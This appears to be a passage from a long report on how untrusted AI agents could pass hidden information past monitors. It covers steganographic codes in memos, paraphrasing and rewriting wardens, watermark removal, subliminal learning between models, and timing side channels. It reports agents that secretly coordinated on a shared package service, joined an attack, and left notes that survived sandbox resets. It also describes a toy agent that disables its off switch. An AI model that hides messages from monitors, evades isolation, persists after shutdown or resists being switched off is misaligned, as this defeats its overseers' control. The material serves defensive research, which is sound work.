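Suppose the task is to guess the firm's budget to within 5%. Without the memo, both readers succeed 10% of the time. With it, the receiver succeeds 60% of the time and the sentinel 15%. The memo raises the receiver's success rate by 50 percentage points and the sentinel's by 5, so the steganographic gap is 45 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives 0.9, which means that nine-tenths of the memo's useful information about the budget is accessible only to the reader with the code.

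This method can expose even perfectly secure hiding because it does not rely on any statistical trace in the text. However, the auditor has to choose the right task. A memo that encodes the budget, for example, might look harmless in a test about delivery dates. The result also depends on the sentinel's ability, since a weaker sentinel may miss a message that a more capable one would read.

Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for using the test. The auditor must be able to intercept the message and show it to both readers, observe their responses without real consequences, and see the effect before the test ends. An auditor can meet all three in the case they studied, where a model writes reasoning for its own later use. The firm could also meet them for messages between two of its own agents. It could not meet them for a memo that reaches an outside supplier, because it cannot run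 copies of the supplier's staff to see how they would bid.

### The warden who rewrites

An active warden can disrupt hidden messages without detecting them, by altering whatever passes through. Postal censors in the Second World War deleted the X's that lovers put at the end of letters, moved the hands of watches in the post, and replaced loose stamps and blank paper. Other censors removed innocent-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random. Ross Anderson tells of a censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased". The recipient's reply, "is father dead or deceased?", suggested that the original wording had carried a hidden message.

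The monitor could replace each of the 20 free choices in the memo with a fixed house wording, such as always "about" and never "roughly", or with one of the four wordings picked at random each time. Either way, the delivered wording no longer depends on the agent's choices, so it can't carry the 40 bits. House wording makes the monitor easier to check, since engineers can verify that equivalent inputs produce identical outputs. Random wording keeps the memos varied, but the agent must not be able to influence the source of the random numbers.

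This is close to Lampson's masking. The monitor doesn't need a reference distribution, a key or a reason to suspect a hidden message. It only has to identify which choices are free, but any it misses can still carry hidden information. If it identifies 15 of the 20 places, the other five can still carry 10 bits.

A monitor may also be able to change only part of the text. Suppose it re-randomises each of the 20 places with a probability of one half, and the sender cannot tell which ones it will alter. The supplier then sees the agent's wording 62.5% of the time and each of the other three wordings 12.5% of the time. By Shannon's formula, each place can still carry about 0.45 bits, or 9 bits for the whole memo. Re-randomising about half of the places therefore removes more than half of the capacity, but a sender can still get a message through over several memos.

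Ross Anderson explains that a warden can block the channel completely if his model of the communication is at least as good as the prisoners' and the hidden information separates cleanly from the open information. If the two are bound together, as in a photograph, he can add only as much noise as he can without ruining the picture. Alice can use a secret key to choose where to hide her message, so he can't concentrate the noise there and can only reduce the channel's capacity.

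A warden can disrupt a hidden channel more easily when the parties have no secret key. *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) shows that the number of errors needed to disrupt such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the length of the text. If 100 errors are enough for a text of 10,000 symbols, then about 1,000 are enough for a million, so the share of symbols the warden has to change falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the hidden message is less robust in the longer text. This would help against parties who use the channel to agree on a key, but not against parties who already have one, and two copies of the same model may start out with a good deal in common.

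### How much detail does the recipient need?

*Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2003) introduced the term "minimal requisite fidelity" for the level of detail at which a message is still good enough for its users but too coarse for a hidden channel. A warden reduces every message to that level, whether or not it looks suspicious. Los Alamos National Laboratory described a plan to route all of a network's traffic through such wardens, so that they would act before an attack instead of reacting to one.

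The method works best on what Fisk and colleagues call structured carriers, whose meaning is fixed by published rules. Their main example is TCP/IP, the protocols that carry internet traffic. The rules define the purpose of each part of a data packet, so a warden can work out which details the receiving computer needs and standardise the others. They conclude that a warden can eliminate certain hidden channels completely, with high assurance. It cannot simply add noise, because changing a packet's destination would send it to the wrong place.

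Pictures and sound are unstructured carriers. They tolerate noise, but human perception sets the limit, and there is no published rule for how much noise people will accept.

The purchasing agent produces both structured outputs, such as payment orders, and much less structured ones, such as memos. For a payment order, the firm can require a supplier from the approved list, amounts copied from a price list, and a reference number that the payment system generates. The agent then cannot choose the last three digits, where Lampson's service hid its data. For a memo, no standard lists which sentences mean the same thing to a manager. A monitor that treats "the supplier is usually reliable" and "the supplier is reliable" as equivalent removes the warning in "usually".

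Hopper and colleagues worked out a precise condition for when a warden can close a channel. Write R for the set of changes the warden may make, so that (x, y) is in R if the warden may turn message x into message y. For each possible replacement y, add up the probabilities of all the messages that the warden could turn into it, and call the largest total δ:

δ = max over y of Σ P(x), summed over every x with (x, y) in R.

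If δ = 1, a single replacement is acceptable for everything Alice is likely to write, so the warden can send it every time and Bob learns nothing. If δ stays below 1, the paper proves that hidden messages can survive, provided that the parties can efficiently generate samples of ordinary messages.

Suppose the agent recommends Supplier A in 80% of its memos and Supplier B in the rest. The monitor may reword a memo freely but may not change the recommendation. The standard memo for A can replace every memo that recommends A but none that recommends B, so δ = 0.8. Rewording cannot close the channel completely, because the choice of supplier remains. That choice carries up to 0.72 bits per memo and is also the information the manager asked for.

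### Does paraphrasing work in practice?

For text, the obvious active warden is a trusted language model that rewrites everything in its own words. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) found that, under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited their best encoding schemes to at most 3 bits per kilobyte of text. A two-kilobyte memo, roughly 300 words, could then carry 6 bits, enough to pick out one of 64 prearranged messages. That is far fewer than 40 bits, but the measurement covers only the schemes they built, and others might carry more.

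Anwar and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to paraphrase better. They first trained a model to use private code words while keeping track of coin flips. Its reasoning was of little use to a comparison model that did not know the code, and the normalised gap in usefulness between the two models was 0.92. They then trained two paraphrasers. The first was trained only to solve the task and keep the original model's answer unchanged, and it did not make the reasoning much more useful to the comparison model. The second was also rewarded for shrinking the gap, and it almost eliminated the gap.

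The successful paraphraser translated the coded reasoning into a form that both models could use, so a monitor could presumably have read it too. This is better than destroying the hidden content because it also shows the monitor what was there. But the training required access to a model that knew the code and a task with answers the researchers could check, and a firm that suspects its agent of signalling to an unknown outsider has neither.

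Paraphrasing can also fail without anyone noticing. Anwar and colleagues cite schemes that survive it, which is possible when the hidden content depends on something a faithful paraphrase must preserve. If a model performs as well with a paraphrase of its reasoning as with the original, the reasoning may contain nothing hidden, or the paraphraser may have left the hidden part intact. If performance falls, the paraphraser may have dropped a legitimate step rather than a hidden message.

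### Taking the random choices away from the sender

Language models offer another way to control free choices, because much of the variation in their text comes from a random draw. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and separate software uses a random number to pick one. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use this to stop an attacker who has taken over a model's server from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, by hiding them in ordinary replies to users.

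The defence records every request, every reply and the seed for the software's random numbers. A separate, trusted server recomputes a random sample of replies with the same model and seed. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs, for instance because the hardware adds numbers in a different order, so an honest reply may not match the recomputed one exactly. The server flags any token that these small differences are unlikely to explain, so the attacker can hide information only within them.

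For a model with 30 billion parameters, the verifier cut the information an undetected attacker could send to less than 0.5% of what the replies could otherwise carry, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of checks. If a model occupied one terabyte and the server sent out a terabyte a day, stealing it would take more than 200 days instead of about one. It follows from a theorem that a hidden message cannot contain more information than the entropy of the outputs the verifier lets through, so the limit holds whichever scheme the attacker uses.

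The theorem also assumes isolation. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker has no side channels such as timing, that nobody can alter the logs, and that the attacker cannot predict which replies the verifier will check. They also exclude models that reveal their weights as part of their intended behaviour, which matters when the agent is untrusted. If training has led the purchasing agent to favour certain wordings when the budget is large, the trusted server will recompute the same wordings and approve them. The check establishes that the reply came from the model, so it protects against a server that tampers with replies but does not detect messages the model itself hides in them.

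### Erasing watermarks as a defence

A watermark is a hidden signal that someone adds to a text or picture to recognise it later. Ross Anderson mentions that in the 1980s Margaret Thatcher apparently had word processors encode their identity in the spaces between words, to trace ministers who leaked documents. Developers of language models can add a watermark by slightly changing how the model chooses words. Rinberg and colleagues place watermarking and steganography on one spectrum, with a typical watermark carrying a single bit indicating whether it is present.

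A monitor wants rewriting to destroy hidden messages, while a watermark's owner wants the watermark to survive it, so proof that watermarks can be removed may be useful to monitors. Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without significantly damaging the output's quality. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. First, the person removing the watermark can judge how well an output responds to its prompt. Second, they can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can turn any good output into any other.

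The proof uses a random walk, in which the remover repeatedly makes a small change to the text and keeps it only if the quality has not dropped. Watermarked texts must be a small fraction of all good texts, or the owner would often mistake other people's writing for the model's. A long enough walk among the good texts will therefore almost certainly end at one without the mark. The remover does not need the secret key or to know which watermark the owner used, and can be less capable than the model that wrote the text.

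In tests on three text watermarks, this procedure brought the average detection score below the usual threshold for all three. For one watermark, the score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 standard deviations above the level of unmarked text. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the originals slightly, by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

A monitor could run the same walk on every memo, but the theorem from Zhang and colleagues guarantees that the walk preserves a text's quality, not its meaning. Their remover can exchange one essay for another that would get the same grade. If the walk runs long enough, the final text hardly depends on where it started, so it can contain almost nothing that the agent chose to put there, hidden or open. A memo recommending Supplier A might turn into an equally well-argued memo recommending Supplier B. The monitor could prevent this with a judge that can identify the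 better supplier, but a firm with such a judge would hardly need the agent's advice. Alternatively, the monitor could fix the recommendation and the supporting facts and let only the wording vary. The walk would then replace the agent's wording but leave whatever the agent had encoded in the recommendation and the facts.

Pushing a watermark below its detection threshold is also easier than erasing a hidden message. A watermark's owner needs strong evidence to declare a text marked, so the remover only has to weaken that evidence. A hidden message may survive similar weakening, especially if the sender and receiver have allowed for some errors.

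Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested such walks in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. They took two texts written for the same prompt, changed one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked a language model which of the two the result had come from. The first model answered correctly in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models, used only where it had failed, together identified the rest correctly. Some trace of the origin therefore survived in every test, although it may have been in the content rather than the wording, since the two starting texts could differ in both. The walks removed watermarks in only 26% of attempts, and in about 10% once people had checked that the text's quality was intact. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% against human judgements, and its mistakes add up over hundreds of steps.

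These results are reassuring for owners of watermarks but discouraging for a monitor that would rely on many small edits. However, both sets of experiments used models that are now well behind the best, and Zhang and colleagues expect removal to get easier as models improve, because better models judge quality better. A monitor also has more freedom than the attacker in these tests, because it can accept flat prose and replace whole paragraphs at once.

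Harel-Canada and colleagues exclude attackers as capable as the original model, because such an attacker could ignore the watermarked text and write a new answer. A firm whose trusted model is as capable as its untrusted agent could likewise ignore the agent's memo and write a new one that contains nothing from the agent, but then it would have no use for the agent. Rewriting is therefore mainly useful when the trusted model can write well enough to rephrase a memo but could not have done the analysis behind it.

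### Choices that the task needs

In Ross Anderson's formula, rewriting can at best reduce the hidden capacity, H(E) − H(M), to zero. It leaves H(M), the information in the meaning, unchanged because the recipient needs it. If an agent recommends one of eight suppliers, its choice can carry up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it ranks all eight, the 8! = 40,320 possible orders can carry up to 15.3 bits. The monitor can remove all 15.3 bits by alphabetizing the list if the order means nothing, but not if the manager has asked for a ranking.

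Timing can carry hidden messages in the same way. Hopper and colleagues define a message broadly enough to include actions, such as using a disk, and pauses, such as waiting an extra half-second between words. If the agent can send its memo at any minute of an eight-hour day, the choice of minute can carry up to log₂ 480 ≈ 8.9 bits. The monitor could remove those bits by holding every memo until five o'clock, but this would also delay urgent ones, such as a warning that a supplier has just gone bankrupt. A random delay of up to an hour would shorten the wait but leave a few bits, because the recipient could still distinguish a morning memo from an afternoon one.

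An agent that signals through its real decisions may have to make them worse. If two suppliers are equally good, the agent can signal through its choice between them, but the firm can prevent this by drawing lots. If one is clearly better, the agent can signal only by sometimes recommending the other. The firm could check a sample of recommendations against a trusted assessment, and could probably catch an agent that often gave up large savings. A choice between quotes that differ by 0.1% would be much harder to question. Honest assessors would disagree about such cases, so the monitor could not tell which choice was the signal.

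Rewriting also does not remove influence that every reader can see. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then accept or reject them based on its own summaries. In the training data, all applicants described as English were rejected and all those described as Welsh were accepted. The training rewarded summaries that described English applicants in a negative tone and Welsh applicants in a positive one, and penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model's decisions matched the biased data about 90% of the time, whereas a rule based on income and expenses would have matched 70%. An untrained copy of the model, given the same summaries, predicted the decisions just as well, so the test found no advantage for a reader with inside knowledge. A faithful paraphraser would have kept the tone because it was part of what the summaries openly conveyed.

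The firm can also restrict what the output says, as well as how it is worded. It might accept only the name of one supplier from a list of eight, delivered at five o'clock each day. The output then carries at most 3 bits a day, or 750 over 250 working days. Whether so few bits can do serious harm depends on what they are about. The manager would lose the reasons for the recommendation and the warning about late deliveries, and the agent could not report that all eight suppliers are a bad choice.

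## How do side effects carry influence past a monitor?

An agent that is allowed only to name one supplier a day still affects more than that day's order. Its choices accumulate in the firm's purchase records, rejected suppliers may stop sending quotes, and its temporary files stay on the server. These side effects are lasting changes that nobody treats as outputs, so a monitor that checks only outputs does not examine them. They can still affect what people and other systems do later, even if the agent does not intend to communicate and nobody knows a code, both of which a hidden message would require.

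### Systems that change their own inputs

A news site's recommendation program predicts which articles users will click. It can become more accurate by modeling its audience better or by changing the audience so that clicks are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call the changes that a system causes in its own future inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". A monitor would approve each recommendation as an ordinary output, but thousands of them together gradually change what readers like and which readers come back.

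Krueger and colleagues showed that a program's tendency to exploit such shifts depends on how engineers train it, even when the measure of success stays the same. In one test, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes 1 from it in the next round. Programs trained the ordinary way, by correcting each guess against the current error, almost never learned this trick.

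The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Programs that happened to guess high had easier rounds afterwards, so they scored well and were copied. In large populations, guessing high often became dominant, although no individual program was optimizing for its future scores.

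The same addition had a similar effect on a simulated news site. Accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed more quickly. Krueger and colleagues had built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so the result shows that a training method can amplify drift but not how much drift happens on real sites. They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which repeatedly moves each program to a different copy of the environment so that another program benefits from any change it makes. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the news site.

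Companies that test chatbots on live users can create the same incentive. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two models that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the new model succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the old one on 30%. The new model's routine drafts are also excellent far more often, which encourages users to bring it difficult requests next. As a result, its average success rate over two rounds is 81.1%, compared with 86.7% for the old model. A company that kept the model with the higher average would keep the worse one. Doing this repeatedly would amount to a slow form of population-based training that favours models whose users ask for easy things.

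Some evidence suggests that stronger effects are possible. In the simulations in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), models trained on users' ratings learned targeted ways to manipulate users into rating them well, and standard tests could miss this. In experiments with 1,401 people, Glickman and Sharot (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 2024) found that interacting with AI systems amplified people's biases significantly more than interacting with other people did.

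A monitor can look for this kind of shift if it also tracks what users ask the agent. Li recommends reporting which tasks users bring to a model alongside how well it does on each. The firm could record which questions the manager asks its purchasing agent. A change in those questions would not prove that the agent caused it, but the firm could test for this by randomly assigning users to different agents and comparing what they ask.

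### Traits hidden in training data

Influence can also pass through data that one model produces and another learns from. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could acquire another model's preferences from data that seemed to have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed much the same procedure:

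1. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded any reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000 replies.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on those replies. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each.

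When the animal was a wolf, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% if training and testing both used the model's standard opening instruction. It rose to as much as 97.9% if both used an instruction that called the model ChatGPT. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model and 100,000 number lists. Its student models named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers, compared with 8% for the original model, though a person checking the training data would have found only numbers.

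A student does not always pick up the teacher's exact preference. When Amjith and colleagues told the teacher to hate cats, its students still named cats as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, so they had mostly picked up the topic rather than the attitude. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's. An auditor who tests only for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss a related one.

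Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts the model's internal activations in a consistent direction. This shift changes the model's answers about animals and slightly changes which numbers it picks for a list. A student trained to produce the same lists learns the same shift, and with it the preference. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher but left the instruction in place, the students acquired almost none of the preference. A different model represents cats differently, so learning to imitate the lists doesn't push it in the same direction.

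A shared base now looks like a strong advantage rather than a strict requirement. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared small models that differed in starting weights, training data order, or both. They counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
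|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The largest gain when both differed was 61.1 points, so transfer can be strong in a particular case even when the median is weak. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also cites work in which preferences passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects.

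In terms of the prisoners' problem, the shared base serves as a secret key that nobody has to agree on. An active warden might try to destroy the signal by shuffling the numbers. Tang and colleagues went further and replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. This preserved between 40% and 92% of the effect in one family of models and between 5% and 36% in another. A warden would therefore have to disturb the frequencies as well, which could spoil data whose frequencies matter, such as a firm's record of past orders.

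These results don't mean that any trait can spread through any data. Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9% when they removed the standard opening instruction it had seen in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a common method that trains only a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when they trained every weight, but in a much smaller model. Most of the experiments also tested preferences for animals, not whether a model can pass on a plan.

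Still, a firm that trains next year's purchasing agent on this year's orders has reason to be careful, especially if both agents use the same base model. The firm could inspect the new agent instead of the data. Amjith and colleagues developed a method that lists the words a student's changed weights favour, and it identified the trait of nearly every student without access to the training data. Because it produces single words, the method may be less suited to detecting a complicated habit, such as favouring suppliers that offer long contracts.

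### A software store that became a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym to measure what its models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. METR, an outside evaluator that spent six days at the company, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. In less than a week, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

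The board was inside an internal service from which the agents installed the software packages they needed for their work. They all used the same copy of the service. As METR understands it, the service is not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate or to prevent them from communicating. Any agent with permission to install a package could also leave a message there.

OpenAI's technical report describes controls meant to prevent unauthorised outbound traffic and connections to prohibited destinations, and to show which network actions each model took. A request to an approved internal service was neither unauthorised traffic nor a connection to a prohibited destination, so the controls did not treat a note left there for another agent as communication. This makes the board an unchecked path that works much like Lampson's storage channels.

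The board, which nobody designed, seems to have begun with a request for help. In May, during training, an agent that could not reach a file left a note asking whether anyone else had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI found that in some training runs, agents first wrote notes as a memory aid or to test a system, and agents that came across them inferred that other agents were present. Training then rewarded some of this behaviour. In one run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

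People saw parts of this before the attack. One internal team observed message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an improvised board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the package service broke down on 4 July, OpenAI removed a shared credential and blocked the routes it knew to be vulnerable. Even then, the leaders of incident response did not understand why the messages mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave notes on the same service. OpenAI had closed particular routes but not the channel itself, a shared store that many agents could change and read.

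The board let agents combine their work. METR found that together they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. Some agents risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the others. A monitor that judged each agent separately could have missed why an agent took that risk, since the benefit went to other agents.

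METR's figures are approximate because its investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and those agents made errors. The investigators also found some communication outside the main board, although they believe it was a small share. OpenAI has since said that it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that its sandboxes share. These changes address the cause more directly than a filter for suspicious notes would, because agents can change the form of a note more easily than which services they share.

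### Judging actions by their outcomes

In all three cases, the actions looked acceptable and nobody had thought to check the outcomes. Developers could try to penalise large changes of any kind instead of listing forbidden actions. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed measuring how much an action changes what the agent could achieve afterwards. The idea is that breaking an expensive machine gets in the way of many goals, including ones the designers forgot to mention.

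The designers give the agent its main goal and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal *i*, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future score the agent could obtain on that goal if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then pursued the goal as well as possible. Future points count slightly less than present ones. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

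The agent then maximises an adjusted reward,

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where R is the original reward, Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and λ sets how cautious the agent should be.

Imagine that the purchasing agent can order some paper or sign an exclusive contract with one supplier. Its two auxiliary goals are to buy cheap toner and to get fast deliveries. The contract would rule out cheap toner but speed up deliveries. With invented scores and λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments by Turner and colleagues, the calculation looks like this:

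| Action | Original reward | Toner score | Delivery score | Penalty | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Order paper | 0.8 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| Sign the contract | 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 0.50 |

The scale is 10 + 6 = 16, so the contract's reward falls by 0.67 × 12/16, or about 0.5. The agent orders paper, although the contract had the higher original reward. It would sign the contract if λ were below about 0.29.

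The formula penalises the faster deliveries as well as the loss of cheap toner. Turner and colleagues include gains in the penalty because penalising losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch, which makes it better able to achieve almost any goal.

Tests of the method used small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal without, for example, pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the method scales to more complex environments, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the same formula.

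The main objection is that the penalty covers only effects that the agent's predictions include. Turner and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that will be shut down after two steps unless it disables its off switch. Its one auxiliary goal gives it a point for every step it stays on, and each future point is worth 0.996 times the one before. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, whereas comparing with being shut down would have made it 250. The version of the agent that compared single steps disabled the switch.

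Turner and colleagues fixed this by having the agent simulate the next nine steps with and without the action. These planning agents had perfect models of their tiny worlds, but no agent has a perfect model of a company or a computer network. The agent that left a note in May would have needed to predict that others would find it, reply, and eventually build a board. A recommendation program would need to predict its readers' tastes next year, and a teacher model would need to predict how its numbers will affect a student model.

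A monitor outside the agent could calculate the penalty and refuse any action whose penalty exceeds a threshold, but it would face the same difficulty. The penalty compares what happens with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and as with noninterference, a monitor can't observe both by watching a single run. The comparison also restarts at every step, so the effects of earlier actions become part of the background. If the monitor fails to foresee an effect when the agent acts, it will not penalize the agent for it later. The penalty seems useful against damage that is large, quick and easy to model, such as a broken machine, but it offers much less protection against the slow and indirect effects that also escape ordinary monitors.

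### What remains after the agent stops

The effects of an agent's actions continue after it is switched off. Some of these effects are welcome, such as the payment ledger's reservations, which cover late charges after the Airlock has shut down. Others let an agent's work continue when its operators believe they have stopped it.

Stored notes are the simplest example. During the July incident, sandbox resets returned some agents to an earlier state and erased their recent memory. But their messages stayed on the board, where the same agents or new ones could read them and carry on. METR also found that agents had set up automatic tools that sent information back to the board after the agents had stopped running. Deleting an agent's memory therefore achieves little if the agent has kept a copy where its successors will look.

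Standing instructions can last even longer. The purchasing agent might set up a monthly order, a rule that forwards certain emails, or a page of advice that every later agent reads before it starts. The supplier will keep delivering until somebody cancels the order, and hired workers may finish an errand for a customer that no longer exists. A firm can limit this by giving every standing instruction a named owner and an expiry date, so that it lapses unless a person renews it, and notes could expire the same way. But this works only where the firm knows the agent can store something, so the firm again faces Lampson's problem of listing every channel.

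An expiry date cannot remove preferences that people have already formed. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. Many were very unhappy to lose it, as Willison (2025) reported in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in a statement that Willison reproduced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reports that complaints had filled Altman's online question session about the launch.

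GPT-4o's past conversations had helped create a group of people who wanted it back, and they succeeded within days, although the model itself could do nothing in the app. This does not show that GPT-4o intended to survive or acted to bring about its return. The users had their own reasons for wanting it back. They had lost a familiar product with little warning, and Altman admitted that a fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" for part of a day. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep its subscribers.

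Developers could also strengthen such loyalty without meaning to. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering answers increased users' trust in a chatbot, their preference for it and their dependence on it. If a company keeps the models that users like best, it may select for attachment, just as population-based training selected for high guesses. A monitor that checked each flattering answer would probably find nothing to block, and by the time the company wanted to withdraw the model, its own customers would defend it.

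## What leaves a computer through timing, power and other physical signals?

Even if the firm forbids the purchasing agent to store or send anything, running the agent still takes time, draws power and warms the room. A chip represents information as voltages, and changing a voltage moves electric current, which produces heat, a magnetic field and faint radio waves. No program can run without these effects, and a monitor that checks requests for files and network connections does not cover them. Any of them becomes an unchecked path if it varies with something secret and somebody can measure it.

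### Accidental leaks and deliberate signals

Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, distinguish two ways a secret can escape like this. In a side channel, a program unintentionally leaks the secret as a by-product of its normal work. Other covert channels require a program that deliberately varies its behaviour to signal to a partner. Buckley and colleagues design against the second kind, which they consider the worst case.

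Paul Kocher's 1996 side-channel attack on encryption software exploited a calculation that lecture slides from Portland State University (2007) show step by step. The calculation goes through a secret key one bit at a time. The computer squares a number at every step, but does an extra multiplication only if the bit is 1. The keys 1011 and 0010 therefore both take four squarings, but the first takes three multiplications and the second takes one. Anyone who times the calculation learns roughly how many 1s the key contains.

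Programmers can close this leak by writing constant-time code, which takes equally long whatever the secret is. This relies on the programmer trying to keep the secret. An untrusted agent could deliberately write code whose running time depends on the secret, so the machine has to prevent the leak.

### Timing on shared hardware

Modern chips have subtler versions of the load signal Lampson described. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory, and whatever one program leaves there affects how fast the next program runs. The second program can therefore learn something about the first by timing itself, even though it can't read the first one's data. Branch predictors, which predict what a program will do next, also retain traces of earlier programs. The official description of a chip's instructions mostly omits caches and branch predictors because they are supposed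 to affect only speed.

A first-hand account on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, describes an early demonstration of a timing channel. The channel used page faults, the pauses when the system has to fetch data from disk, and was about as fast as email for short messages. Closing it would have required extra bookkeeping and disk reads. A related channel used demand for the processor. Closing that one would have required the system to reserve time slots for users with higher clearances and leave the processor idle whenever those users didn't need it.

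Steven Lipner had considered the general problem in 1975, in a reply to Lampson. As Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels* summarises it, one solution would be to give each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity. Suppose a job needs ten seconds of processing but takes 14 because another program is busy. The virtual clock shows ten seconds, so the job can't detect the other program. But a person waiting for the result can still time the job with a watch and see that it took 14.

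Lipner doubted for this reason that virtual time could solve the problem. He concluded that designers could close Lampson's storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty" and might be impossible where programs share physical resources. The point about watches applies to any agent that deals with people. For example, a supplier can time the purchasing agent's replies, whatever clock the firm gives the agent.

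### Encrypted replies that reveal their topic

Timing also leaks information over a network. Chatbots usually stream their replies, sending each piece of text as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words, but an eavesdropper can still see when each piece was sent and can work out its size, because an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how well the topic of an encrypted conversation with a language model can be recognised from packet sizes and timings alone. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and asked each of 28 language models every version 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted traffic, and trained classifiers to pick out the money laundering questions. On a scale where 100% is perfect and random guessing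 scores about 50%, the best classifier scored at least 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71.2%.

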